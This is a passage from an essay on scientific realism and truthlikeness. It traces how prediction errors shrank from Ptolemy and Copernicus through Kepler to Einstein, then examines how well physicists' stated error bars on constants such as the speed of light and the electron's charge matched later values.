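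Expected truthlikeness can differ from real truthlikeness. In 1780, before William Herschel found Uranus, astronomers knew of six planets. A careful astronomer that year might have given a probability of 0.9 to six planets and 0.1 to seven. On the scale used above, the answer 6 then has an expected truthlikeness of 0.995, but its real truthlikeness is 0.90. The ranking is also wrong, since the answer 5 gets an expected truthlikeness of 0.945 and the true answer, 8, gets only 0.905. The astronomer's arithmetic was correct and the probabilities were reasonable on the evidence, but they gave no weight to the actual number.

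Niiniluoto replies that an estimate can be wrong and still be the best guide available. Fallibilists treat claims about truth as conjectures too, so demanding certainty only about truthlikeness is unfair, and under suitable conditions on the evidence the estimate approaches the real value. I think this is a sound defence of estimating. Geodesists also estimate the flattening of the Earth, and nobody concludes that they can't learn its value. But the reply doesn't answer Laudan's complaint about the argument from success. The probabilities in the formula already reflect how well each theory has done in tests, so a successful theory gets a high estimate more or less automatically. The estimate therefore can't be independent evidence that success is a sign of truth.

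The formula also requires a list of possible truths, the distances between them and a probability for each. We can write all of these down for the number of planets, and logicians have worked out the details for simple artificial languages. Nobody has a list of the possible alternatives to a theory like general relativity, let alone agreed distances between them, so scientists who call it closer to the truth than Newton's theory are relying on something else, most often how well it predicts.

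## Planetary predictions, and old theories as limits of new ones

For nearly two thousand years astronomers have predicted where among the stars a planet will appear on a given night. A careful observer can measure each error as an angle, whatever theory they hold, so these predictions provide an unusually long record of how prediction changes when theories do.

Before computers, one person would use a theory's geometry to calculate general tables of planetary motion, and another would use the tables to work out an ephemeris, a list of positions day by day. In 1500 most European astronomers relied on the Alfonsine Tables, which scholars in Toledo had compiled in the thirteenth century from Ptolemy's theory. In that theory the Earth stands still, and each planet moves on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger one. Nicolaus Copernicus published his Sun-centred theory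 in 1543, and in 1551 Erasmus Reinhold used it to calculate the Prutenic Tables.

### Whether Copernicus's tables were better

In August 1593 Tycho Brahe, the most accurate observer before the telescope, found Mars at a longitude of 346°7½′ (an arcminute, ′, is a sixtieth of a degree). The Copernican tables had put it at 342°0′, more than 4° short, and the Alfonsine tables at 351°26′, more than 5° too far along. The full Moon is about half a degree wide, so both tables missed by at least eight Moon-widths. Errors this large came back every 32 years and lasted several weeks (Gingerich 2011, *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*).

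Those were the worst weeks. For a more general picture, Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, used modern calculations of the planets' true sixteenth-century positions to graph the errors of two leading ephemeris-makers. Johannes Stoeffler worked from the old tables, and Johannes Stadius was the first to base a major ephemeris on Copernicus. In both traditions the error for Mars reached about 5°. The new system was no simpler either, since Copernicus needed 18 circles for motions in longitude and Ptolemy needed 15. Gingerich also found no sign that astronomers before Copernicus had been adding epicycles to rescue a failing theory, since Stoeffler's positions closely match plain Ptolemaic theory.

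Kuhn took a similar view in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, although in 1957 he had written that Reinhold's tables were measurably better for most purposes. *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, an article in *Inference*, supports his earlier view. It collects the comparisons Tycho made in his observing notebooks between the sky and the two sets of predictions. There are 301 for longitude, including a few ties.

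| | Comparisons | Copernicus closer | Ptolemy closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 59 | 51 | 7 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 35 | 7 |
| Saturn | 46 | 30 | 16 |
| Mercury | 32 | 20 | 11 |
| Venus | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Moon | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Sun | 73 | 15 | 54 |
| All | 301 | 172 | 122 |

The two findings are compatible, because Gingerich's concerns the largest errors and this one concerns typical errors. The median error listed for Mars is about 3° for the older tables and a little under 1° for the Copernican ones. But the 59 comparisons amount to far fewer than 59 independent tests, since 31 of them come from 1591 and 1593. Ptolemy did better on latitude, the angle above or below the Sun's yearly path, in 84 of 132 comparisons for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn.

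Copernicus's tables were usually better than the Alfonsine Tables for the longitudes of the outer planets, but worse for the Sun, Venus and most latitudes, and their largest errors were about the same size. The improvement for the outer planets probably owes little to putting the Sun at the center, because the two arrangements predict essentially the same positions when given corresponding numbers. The Alfonsine Tables still used almost all of Ptolemy's numbers, which were more than a thousand years old, while Copernicus could update them using later observations.

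### Kepler's tables

The large Copernican error for Mars came from how Copernicus modelled the Earth's motion. He had every other planet speed up when nearer the Sun, but he kept the Earth at a constant speed because he had converted Ptolemy's steadily turning epicycles into the Earth's orbit. Johannes Kepler, who inherited Tycho's observations, thought this made no physical sense. If the Earth also sped up when nearer the Sun, its orbit had to be only half as far off-centre as Copernicus supposed.

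Kepler tested this by triangulation. Mars returns to the same point in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is 43 days short of two full orbits. Sightings 687 days apart therefore show Mars at the same point from two different places, and with enough of them Kepler could trace the Earth's path. The Earth's orbit was indeed half as far off-centre, and the correction cut the largest errors for Mars from nearly 5° to about half a degree.

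Most of the remaining error came from giving Mars a circular orbit, which put it up to 8′ out of place as seen from the Sun. Tycho's observations were usually accurate to 2′, so Kepler rejected an 8′ error and eventually replaced the circle with an ellipse. Gingerich puts the largest errors after that at about 2′. A biography of Kepler hosted by the University of St Andrews gives a larger figure, saying that the Rudolphine Tables, which Kepler published in 1627, kept Mars within 10′. An error of 10′ is still a thirtyfold improvement on 5°, and the University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe and Astronomical Tables* also gives about thirty times as the general improvement over earlier and competing tables.

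| Source of the positions | Theory | Error for Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonsine Tables, 13th century | Ptolemy | up to about 5° |
| Prutenic Tables, 1551 | Copernicus | up to nearly 5° |
| Rudolphine Tables, 1627 | Kepler | up to 2′ or 10′ |
| NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, today | Einstein | roughly 0.001″ |

Since 5° is 18,000″, the error has shrunk by a factor of more than ten million, nearly all of it after Copernicus.

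Kepler predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi observed the crossing from Paris. Kepler's predicted position was off by 10′, compared with about 5° for the older tables. In *An Analysis of Kepler's Rudolphine Tables*, Athreya and Gingerich recomputed this prediction and the one for Venus's crossing in 1639, and concluded that these successes did much to win acceptance for Kepler's ellipses.

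### Accuracy without a better account, and the reverse

Copernicus had the Earth move around the Sun, but the worst errors in predicted planetary positions remained. Kepler kept Copernicus's arrangement and removed most of the error. According to Tufts University's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014), a set of notes for a philosophy course, astronomers could have built Kepler's orbits into Tycho's system, in which the Sun circles a stationary Earth and the planets circle the Sun. They could even have built them into Ptolemy's system, with comparable accuracy.

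Several other ovals fitted the data as well as the ellipse did, and Kepler's friend David Fabricius matched the observations with a set of circles. The ellipse was an excellent choice, but Kepler chose it because the Sun sits at one focus, which suited his false belief that an emanation from the Sun pushes the planets along.

Laudan argues that a new theory might describe the hidden mechanism better than its rival and still predict worse. Copernicus's latitudes for the outer planets are close to an example. A realist therefore can't conclude from shrinking prediction errors alone that theories are describing what exists more accurately.

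Still, the rival systems implied different distances to the planets. In Ptolemy's system Mars never comes closer to the Earth than the Sun is, while in Copernicus's it comes to about half the Sun's distance. Tycho spent years trying to measure how close Mars comes from the small shift in its position between evening and morning. In 1587 he got the Copernican value and wrote to several colleagues about it. But the shift was too small to measure with the naked eye, because the Sun and planets are about twenty times further away than astronomers then believed. Tycho's conclusion about Mars was true, but it came from errors in his table for correcting the bending of light near the horizon, which he had built using the wrong solar distance. He later found the mistake and stopped mentioning the measurement.

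Kepler's triangulation works as evidence only if the planets circle the Sun, so Copernicus's idea from 1543 helped produce an accurate orbit in 1609. This is some evidence that getting the arrangement right is connected to predicting well. But the benefit can take two generations to arrive, and anyone judging by accuracy in 1590 would have seen a mixed picture.

### The missing 43 arcseconds

Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained Kepler's ellipses. A planet attracted only by the Sun, with a force that falls off as the square of the distance, traces the same ellipse forever, so its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, stays in the same direction. The pulls of the other planets make the ellipse turn slowly. They turn Mercury's by about 531″ per century, and Venus causes more than half of that.

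Mercury's perihelion turns faster than that. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859, and Simon Newcomb later settled its size at 43″ per century. Le Verrier attributed it to an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit, a reasonable guess, since he had helped discover Neptune by explaining irregularities in Uranus's motion the same way. Nobody found the planet, and by the 1890s most astronomers had given up on it.

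In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the extra turn from general relativity, his new theory of gravity. In each orbit the perihelion advances by

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

radians, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the orbit, and e its eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle. Putting in the numbers for Mercury:

- GM/c² = (1.327 × 10²⁰) / (8.988 × 10¹⁶) = 1,477 metres
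- a(1 − e²) = 5.791 × 10¹⁰ × (1 − 0.206²) = 5.545 × 10¹⁰ metres
- advance per orbit = 6π × 1,477 / (5.545 × 10¹⁰) = 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1036″
- Mercury makes 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1036″ = 43.0″

Einstein did not adjust anything to get this. Physicists had measured every number in the formula for other reasons.

That matters because an adjustable formula could easily have matched the 43″. Wells (2011), in *When effective theories predict*, imagines two physicists before Einstein, Bob and Alice, who each add a small term to Newton's law. Bob's term changes the gravitational potential (the energy due to the Sun's pull) by a fraction R/r and Alice's by R²/r², where r is the distance from the Sun and R is a new constant of nature. Both terms make a planet's elliptical orbit turn. On Wells's formulas, Bob can match Mercury's 43″ by setting R to about 4.4 km, and Alice by setting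 hers to about 9,000 km.

Deciding between the two laws requires a second planet. For the Earth, Bob's law gives a drift of 3.8″ per century and Alice's gives 1.4″. Einstein's formula also gives 3.8″, and it agrees with Bob's law for every planet because Bob's 4.4 km is exactly three times GM/c². Bob would have had the right drifts for all the planets without knowing where his constant came from, and without the curved spacetime from which Einstein derived it.

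### How Newton's law comes out of Einstein's

In general relativity, matter curves space and time, and a planet follows the straightest available path through them rather than being pulled by a force across empty space. Newton's law still follows from the theory when gravity is weak and everything moves slowly compared with light. Under those conditions, the only part of the curvature that matters is the slowing of clocks near the Sun, by the fraction GM/(rc²). The straightest path for a slow body then has an acceleration of GM/r² toward the Sun, as in Newton's law.

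The equations for an orbit show the same thing. Let r be the planet's distance from the Sun, u be 1/r, φ be the angle it has travelled round the Sun, and h be the constant product of r and its sideways speed.

Newton: d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h²

Einstein: d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h² + 3GMu²/c²

Einstein's equation is Newton's with one extra term. Dividing that term by Newton's term gives 3h²u²/c², and since hu is the planet's sideways speed v, the ratio is 3v²/c². Mercury moves at about 47 km a second, so the extra term is less than a ten-millionth of Newton's.

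Energy shows the pattern more fully, because there the correction is a whole series. The energy of motion of a body of mass m, according to relativity, is

mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) = ½mv² × (1 + ¾(v/c)² + ⅝(v/c)⁴ + …)

Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², is the first term of the relativistic series. The remaining terms are its error, which anyone with the new theory can calculate for any speed. For Mercury the error is about two parts in a hundred million. At half the speed of light the true energy is 24 percent higher than Newton's value. The series explains both why Newton's mechanics passed two centuries of tests and where it fails.

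Physicists often say that Newton's theory is the limit of Einstein's as the speed of light, c, goes to infinity. Laudan is suspicious of this because relativity requires c to have one fixed value, and a derivation that contradicts the theory it starts from proves little. But he accepts that most such derivations can be repaired by keeping c fixed and making v small, as in the series above.

Kepler's laws are in turn a limiting case of Newton's, for planets too light to disturb one another. So from Kepler to Newton to Einstein, each later theory reproduces the one before under stated conditions and can be used to calculate the earlier theory's error elsewhere.

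### Effective theories

All those error estimates come from the later theory. But physicists can sometimes estimate a theory's error before they have its successor. They do this by treating the theory as an effective theory, an approximation that is reliable over a limited range of distances or energies.

The method is to write down the law together with every correction its basic principles allow, expanded in powers of a small ratio. Each correction has an unknown coefficient. The physicist keeps the first few terms and estimates the error from the first one left out, assuming its coefficient is not too far from 1. Physicists call that assumption naturalness.

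Wells argues that astronomers who thought this way would have expected Mercury's perihelion to drift, and could have guessed roughly how much. Bob's law has a correction R/r, where R is an unknown length. The only length that can be made from G, the Sun's mass and the speed of light is GM/c², or about 1.5 km. Setting R equal to it predicts a drift of about 14″ per century for Mercury. The true figure is three times that, so the estimate is good for one made without any theory of curved spacetime. It does involve some hindsight, because before Einstein physicists had little reason to expect the speed of light to set the scale for corrections to gravity, and someone who preferred Alice's form of correction would have got a drift far too small to notice.

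Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of radioactive beta decay made good predictions at low energies, but its corrections grow with energy, and at several hundred billion electronvolts it gives probabilities greater than 1. Physicists therefore knew roughly where the theory had to fail well before 1983, when they found the W particle, which carries the force responsible for beta decay and has a mass of about 80 billion electronvolts.

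Estimates of this kind are only as reliable as the assumptions about which terms to include and how large the coefficients are. The best-known failure is the energy of empty space, where the natural estimate exceeds the value astronomers infer by dozens of powers of ten. Even a good estimate concerns only a theory's predictions. Very different theories of short distances can lead to the same effective theory at long ones, so knowing that a theory is accurate to one part in a billion does not tell physicists which of its entities will survive in later theories.

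### From shrinking errors to convergence

The succession of theories from Kepler to Newton to Einstein is the best evidence for convergent realism. Prediction errors fell by large factors, each later theory explains why the one before it worked, and physicists can often tell in advance how far to trust the current one. A convergent realist would infer that the series is getting closer to the truth about gravity.

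Epicycles show what is missing from that inference. Anyone who adds enough circles can match any regularly repeating path as closely as they like, for the same reason that a sum of pure tones can reproduce any steady musical note. A line of astronomers could have added one circle per generation, and their errors would have shrunk toward zero. Each scheme would have contained the previous one as the case where the newest circle has zero size, yet every scheme would have kept the Earth stationary. A realist can answer that every new circle needs new numbers fitted to the data, whereas Einstein accounted for Mercury's 43″ without fitting any. That is a good answer, but it relies on how the theory achieved its accuracy, so shrinking errors and limiting cases are not enough by themselves.

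In 1962, Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both argued that Newton's mechanics cannot really be derived from Einstein's, because "mass" means different things in the two theories. Newton's mass is a fixed property of a body, and no process changes the total, while Einstein's can turn into energy. For Feyerabend, classical mass belongs to the body alone, while relativistic mass also depends on who is measuring. On this view, the low-speed equations derived from relativity look like Newton's, but their symbols stand for Einstein's quantities, so physicists have derived a special case of relativity and abandoned Newton's theory.

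Realists usually reply with Kripke and Putnam's theory of reference, on which "mass" could always have referred to whatever makes bodies hard to accelerate, however badly Newton described it. The philosopher Hartry Field pointed out in 1973 that relativity complicates this reply, because it has two quantities that Newton's word could refer to. Rest mass is the same for every observer, but the total rest mass of the particles in a nuclear reaction changes. Relativistic mass, the total energy divided by c², is conserved, but it varies with the observer's motion. Newton believed that mass was both conserved and the same for every observer. Field concluded that Newton's word referred partly to each quantity.

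The ambiguity is small wherever Newton's theory works. The two candidates differ by a fraction of about ½(v/c)², which for Mercury is one part in 80 million. The objection barely affects predictions, since followers of both theories measure Mercury's drift in arcseconds and mean the same thing by it. It is a stronger objection to the claim that later theories describe the same things better, because the change from a force to curved spacetime does not shrink at low speeds.

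Laudan's broader objection rests on a strict definition of a limiting case. Every quantity that has a value in the old theory must also have one in the new theory, and the two values must be the same or very close under conditions the new theory permits. So everything the old theory says exists must also exist in the new one. Nineteenth-century physicists had laws for the density of the ether and for its interaction with matter. Relativity has no ether, so these laws can't be limiting cases of it, even though the equations of light survived.

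He lists many other cases. Newton's physics did not keep most of René Descartes's laws, the wave theory of light dropped the mechanisms of the particle theory, and modern genetics does not contain Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. He says scientists did not object to such losses, and he knows of nobody who criticized the wave theory for dropping the particle theory's mechanisms. Some realists answer that the claim covers only mature sciences, but they tend to define a mature science as one whose successive theories are related as limiting cases, which makes the claim true by definition.

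One of his examples is weaker than it looks. He correctly notes that Copernicus's system did not retain the equant, an off-centre point in Ptolemy's theory from which a planet's motion appears uniform, but Kepler's theory brought back something very like it. In a Keplerian orbit, the planet's motion appears almost uniform from the empty focus, the one without the Sun. The discrepancy is at most about e²/4 radians, which for Mars, with eccentricity e = 0.093, is 7 or 8 arcminutes, the 8′ that Kepler refused to accept. Ptolemy's device is therefore nearly a limiting case of Kepler's law for nearly circular orbits, although Kepler rejected the epicycles and the stationary Earth.

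Laudan is right that limiting cases in his strict sense are rare, and arguably even Newton's theory fails his test, since general relativity has no gravitational force. In the planetary cases, a set of equations carries over, along with the successful predictions made with them. This is less than R3 requires, since R3 is the thesis that new theories also preserve the things their predecessors appeared to be about.

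In *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, Gyenis (2025) defends a claim modest enough to survive these objections. It concerns which situations a theory lets physicists tell apart by observation. For example, astronomers using Newtonian theory can distinguish a region containing a planet on one orbit from one containing a planet on a slightly different orbit. Gyenis proposes that later physics has always kept the distinctions that earlier physics drew successfully, and has added finer ones. If this pattern has held so far, it will probably continue.

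This is compatible with the pessimistic induction, the argument that present theories will probably turn out false because so many successful past ones did. Physicists can give up the ether and still tell apart every pair of situations they could tell apart before. It is also plausible to expect such distinctions to survive because physicists would be very unlikely to discard a theory that makes successful distinctions if nothing else they had could make them.

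The obvious objection is Kuhn loss, in which a new theory fails to reproduce some success of the old one. Gyenis replies that in the cases he knows of, physicists either lost an explanation but no predictions, or kept using the old equation. In the early twentieth century, René Blondlot mistakenly believed he could detect a new radiation, N-rays, and physicists later dropped the idea because N-rays had never been real. Gyenis sets such mistakes aside if ordinary precautions against bias would have exposed them.

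The argument has several weaknesses. Gyenis illustrates the historical premise without defending it in full, and his allowance for mistakes makes it harder to refute. He also counts as "physics" all the theories physicists accept at a time, including old ones they keep for convenience, such as classical thermodynamics. Part of the continuity therefore arises because physicists seldom discard useful tools, which is no sign that their newest theory is nearer the truth. A new theory can also be less accurate than the old one on some questions. Astronomers who switched to Copernican tables got worse latitudes for the outer planets, a loss that lasted until Kepler. This doesn't refute Gyenis, since the old tables were still available.

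Even if the claim is true, it covers only what observers can distinguish, so van Fraassen could accept it without believing in anything unobservable. It also does not imply that errors shrink to zero, because physicists could keep drawing finer distinctions forever while some facts made no difference to anything they could measure.

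## Measured constants and their error bars

A physicist who measures a constant of nature, such as the speed of light, cannot check the result against the true value the way an astronomer can check a prediction of where Mars will be. The physicist therefore publishes an estimate of the error along with the value. A result of 10.0 ± 0.2 means that whoever measured it thinks the true value probably lies between 9.8 and 10.2. The figure after the ± is usually one standard deviation, or one sigma. If errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the true value lies within one sigma of the result 68 percent of the time, within two sigma 95 percent of the time, and more than five sigma away about once in 1.7 million cases.

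Grégis (2022), in *On the meaning of uncertainty of measurement*, quotes a definition of uncertainty as "a measure of how well one believes one knows" the true value. Physicists have a long record of such beliefs because they have repeatedly measured the same constants with better and better instruments.

### Grading old error bars

One way to test the error bars on a measured constant is to count how often a much more precise later value falls outside the ranges given by older measurements. If the measurers judged their errors well, a 98 percent range should miss the later value about 2 percent of the time. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, called the share of misses the surprise index. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, explain that a later value counts as a miss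 if it lies more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old result.

The test assumes that the later value is nearer the truth. In 1926 Albert Michelson measured the speed of light as 299,796 km/s, give or take 4. In 1942 Raymond Birge reviewed the measurements and recommended 299,776, also give or take 4. Judged against Birge's value, Michelson's was off by five of his own error bars. But the modern value is 299,792.458, which is within one error bar of Michelson's value and about four from Birge's. The assumption is safer when the later measurement is far more precise, because its error can then be several times larger than stated and still be small compared with the old one. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, therefore compared only pairs in which the new stated error was much smaller than the old, which would have ruled out using Birge's value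 to test Michelson's.

In 1961 the statistician W. J. Youden wrote in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of either one's stated error. Henrion and Fischhoff later compared particle properties and fundamental constants from early compilations with much more accurate values from a recent one. According to Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, 7 percent of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98 percent ranges. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

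Other summaries of the smaller sets give different numbers. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of expert judgment gives the same 7 percent for the 306 particle estimates but 0 to 29 percent for the other sets, and Hammitt and Shlyakhter put the index at about 10 to 40 percent. By any of these accounts, surprises were typically several times as common as they should have been.

The physicists had mostly published standard errors, not 98 percent ranges. Henrion and Fischhoff calculated the ranges by assuming a normal distribution, so a surprise could mean either that the stated sigma was too small or that the errors weren't normally distributed. One set of 27 measurements in the NRC's table hints at the second explanation. The middle range that should have held half of the true values held 41 percent, but 11 percent fell outside the 98 percent range. The measurers had judged their ordinary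 errors fairly well but had badly underestimated the chance of a large one.

### The speed of light

Henrion and Fischhoff also plotted measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958, with error bars of one standard error. The measurements agree with one another for years at a time and then shift together by much more than their error bars, rather than closing in steadily on the modern value. The researcher Anders Sandberg recounts in a blog post, *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), that the values from the 1930s and 1940s were so low that some physicists proposed that the speed of light was changing.

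*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) follows that episode. Michelson had begun a new experiment near Laguna Beach, California, in 1929. Light bounced off a spinning mirror to a fixed one and back. Because the spinning mirror had turned slightly by then, the returning beam landed a little to one side, and the size of that shift gave the speed of light. Michelson died early on, and his collaborators Pease and Pearson took almost 3,000 readings over two years. Other physicists then used different methods and got nearly the same answer.

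| Year | Who | Speed (km/s) | Stated error | Distance from the modern value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 | 3.1 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 | 1.4 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 | 1.8 |
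| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Individually, the measurements from 1937 to 1941 were not bad, but all of them were too low, and Birge's recommended value was the worst in the table by the test's standard. Combining the results reduced his stated error but brought his value no closer to the true one, because combining them could not remove an error they shared.

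In 1957, Birge noted that eight results from six investigators using four methods had agreed with one another twice as well as their stated errors implied they should. Independent measurements should scatter by about as much as their errors, so he concluded that these had not been independent. A new apparatus gives wild results at first, so the investigator hunts for faults "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!" Even when nobody cheats, this search removes faults that push a result away from the accepted value and leaves in those that push it closer.

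Birge arguably contributed to the problem. He had already suggested 299,776 in 1934, partly from preliminary Laguna Beach data. He also produced the stated error of 6 in the table, by splitting the readings into a sharply peaked "good" group and a spread-out "bad" group and taking the error from the good one. The spread of all the readings is 13.3, which puts the Laguna Beach result only a little over one standard deviation from the true value.

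The agreement ended when engineers began measuring distances with radar. In the Second World War the British guided bombers with a radar system called Oboe, which calculated an aircraft's position from the speed of light and the time a signal took to return. Oboe's engineers found that Birge's value made their distances systematically wrong. After the war Carl Aslakson found a similar mismatch between distances from an American radar system and ground surveys. He checked everything else before working backward to the speed of light, and got 299,792.4. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently analysed the same mismatch, and her correction implied 299,792.3. Isaac attributes the change to the greater precision of the radar work. It probably also mattered that the engineers could compare their results with surveyed distances, because adjusting optical equipment could not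 make those distances agree with Birge's value.

Expectations have also skewed other measurements. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, by the physicist Monwhea Jeng, describes how Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, its g-factor, in 1915. Their model led them to expect 1, and they reported a value close to 1, but the correct value is close to 2.

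### Millikan's electron

The most famous case is the charge of the electron, where we can follow a single error in detail. Robert Millikan sprayed oil droplets between two metal plates and timed each one as it fell under gravity and then rose in an electric field. He calculated the droplet's charge from the two speeds. Droplets picked up ions from the air, so their charge changed in jumps, and it was always a whole multiple of one unit, the charge of the electron.

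The calculation also needs the viscosity of air, which is a measure of how strongly the air resists the droplet. In *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant* (1913), Millikan took great care over errors that repetition cannot reveal. He had already found one in his earlier apparatus, where a droplet could drift slowly toward or away from the telescope, always in the same direction. A drift of 5 mm changed the measured speed by 1 percent, but the observer could not see it. This had thrown off the earlier work by nearly 2 percent. He built a telescope with such a shallow focus that a drift of half a millimetre blurred the droplet.

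Millikan was as careful about viscosity, which enters the formula to the power 3/2, so a 0.5 percent error in viscosity causes a 0.75 percent error in the charge. Two physicists made new measurements for him by completely different methods, neither knowing the other's result, and agreed within one part in 600. He then chose the determination he considered best from each of five methods. All five lay within one part in 1,000 of their average, and he concluded that the true value did too. In a footnote he set aside some German measurements that were about 1.3 percent higher, because the tubes used were too narrow for an accurate result.

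Millikan measured the electron's charge as 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with a stated error of 0.003. The modern value is 1.6022, so he was off by 0.6 percent, or 3.4 times his stated error. Henrion and Fischhoff attribute this to a faulty value for the viscosity of air. To cause an error that large, the viscosity had to be about 0.4 percent too low, roughly four times the error Millikan thought possible. So the five methods used to measure viscosity had agreed with one another, but all gave values that were too low.

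The number of error bars between Millikan's electron charge and the modern value depends on whose error estimate one uses. NIST, the US standards laboratory, gives his final 1917 result as 4.774 ± 0.002 in an older unit. The modern value in that unit is 4.803, about 15 error bars away. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists a much larger error for 1917, close to the 1913 error.

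The physicist Richard Feynman said that each measurement after Millikan's came out a little higher than the last, because physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a mistake, while those who got a number close to it didn't look so hard. The record that SciPython collects doesn't fit this story very well.

| Year | Who | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ C) | Stated error | Distance from the modern value, in stated errors |
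|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 | 0.0030 | 3.4 low |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 | 0.0023 | 4.3 low |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 | 0.0048 | 0.7 low |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 | 0.0010 | 0.9 high |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 | 0.0027 | 6.4 low |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops, new viscosity | 1.6071 | 0.0037 | 1.3 high |
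| 1951 | DuMond and Cohen | Best fit to many experiments | 1.60185 | 0.000023 | 14 low |

X-ray values, which don't depend on the viscosity of air, rose above the modern value within three years. Wadlund's 1928 result does look tied to Millikan's. But according to an answer on Skeptics Stack Exchange, a contradictory X-ray value had been published by 1929, and physicists had recognized the viscosity problem by 1935. The pull toward an accepted value is much better documented for the speed of light than for the electron's charge.

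The 1951 row is more troubling than Feynman's story. From Millikan's value to DuMond and Cohen's, the actual error fell by a factor of about 30, while the stated error fell by a factor of 130. The later value was much closer to the truth, but relative to its stated error, it was off by about four times as much as Millikan's.

### Forty-one thousand measurements

People tend to retell the embarrassing anecdotes from the history of physics. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, avoided this bias by collecting about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, particle physics, nuclear physics and comparisons between laboratories. He included only quantities that had at least five independent measurements with clear error bars.

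He also removed the assumption that later values are better. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, x₁ ± u₁ and x₂ ± u₂, he calculated

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

which is the gap between them in units of their combined error. If one group reports 100 ± 3 and another 110 ± 4, the combined error is 5 and z is 2. Nobody needs to know the true value. If the error bars are right and errors are normal, z should exceed 2 in about 5 percent of pairs and almost never exceed 5.

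| | Pairs more than 2 sigma apart | More than 5 sigma apart | Sigmas needed to cover 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

In the laboratory comparisons, 5-sigma disagreements were about 200,000 times as common as they would be under a bell curve. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. On the curve Bailey fitted to the nuclear data, doubling the size of a large disagreement makes it only about four times as rare. On a bell curve, a 10-sigma disagreement is tens of quadrillions of times as rare as a 5-sigma one.

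Medical researchers judge the size of their errors about as well as physicists do, but physicists' errors are smaller relative to the quantities they measure, and they shrink faster. Uncertainty in nuclear and particle physics typically halves every 15 years, and for the fundamental constants it halves about twice as fast. A new nuclear measurement is typically twice as precise as the best earlier one. New medical measurements are typically less precise than the best earlier ones, since halving the error can require nearly four times as many patients. These comparisons don't measure how often medical findings hold up when a study is repeated.

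Bailey rules out several easy explanations for the heavy tails. Old, sloppy work is not the cause, because the tails are heaviest in comparisons between laboratories, and most of those data were recent. Publication bias alone can't explain them either, since with normal errors, researchers would have to throw away millions of studies to get one false 5-sigma result. Understating every error by the same factor would widen the bell curve without making its tails heavier.

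He thinks the main causes are mistakes and unsuspected systematic errors. Physicists at the LEP collider near Geneva traced odd changes in its magnets to current leaking from local railway lines. A German group's 1996 measurement of the gravitational constant was 50 sigma from the accepted value, and it took eight years to find the wrong assumption behind it. At NIST, a ring that held samples in place slipped slowly for 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive half-lives. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 when the true figure was about 31.

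Researchers look for such faults by varying the conditions and seeing whether the result changes. A large fault usually shows up, but a check that shares people, equipment or theory with the original measurement can miss it. In Bailey's model, tails as heavy as those he found correspond to only a few independent checks per measurement.

Bailey also found evidence for the pull toward earlier results. In physics, but not in medicine, measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart. Agreement was worst in the comparisons between laboratories, where nobody knows the expected answer or what the others got. Some of that gap surely comes from the wide mix of laboratories and materials, but it suggests that physicists' agreement elsewhere partly reflects what they expected to find. Bailey points out that disagreement among measurements can show only the minimum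 error, since all of them may agree and be wrong.

Great care does help. The tails were much lighter when he looked only at measurements of physical standards, such as length and mass, by six leading national laboratories. He would still expect about one in a thousand of these results to be a 5-sigma outlier. The Particle Data Group, which compiles particle measurements, says its graphs of past values mostly show "a dull progression toward greater precision", though Sandberg disputed the word "dull" after looking at the same graphs.

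### Smaller errors and overconfidence

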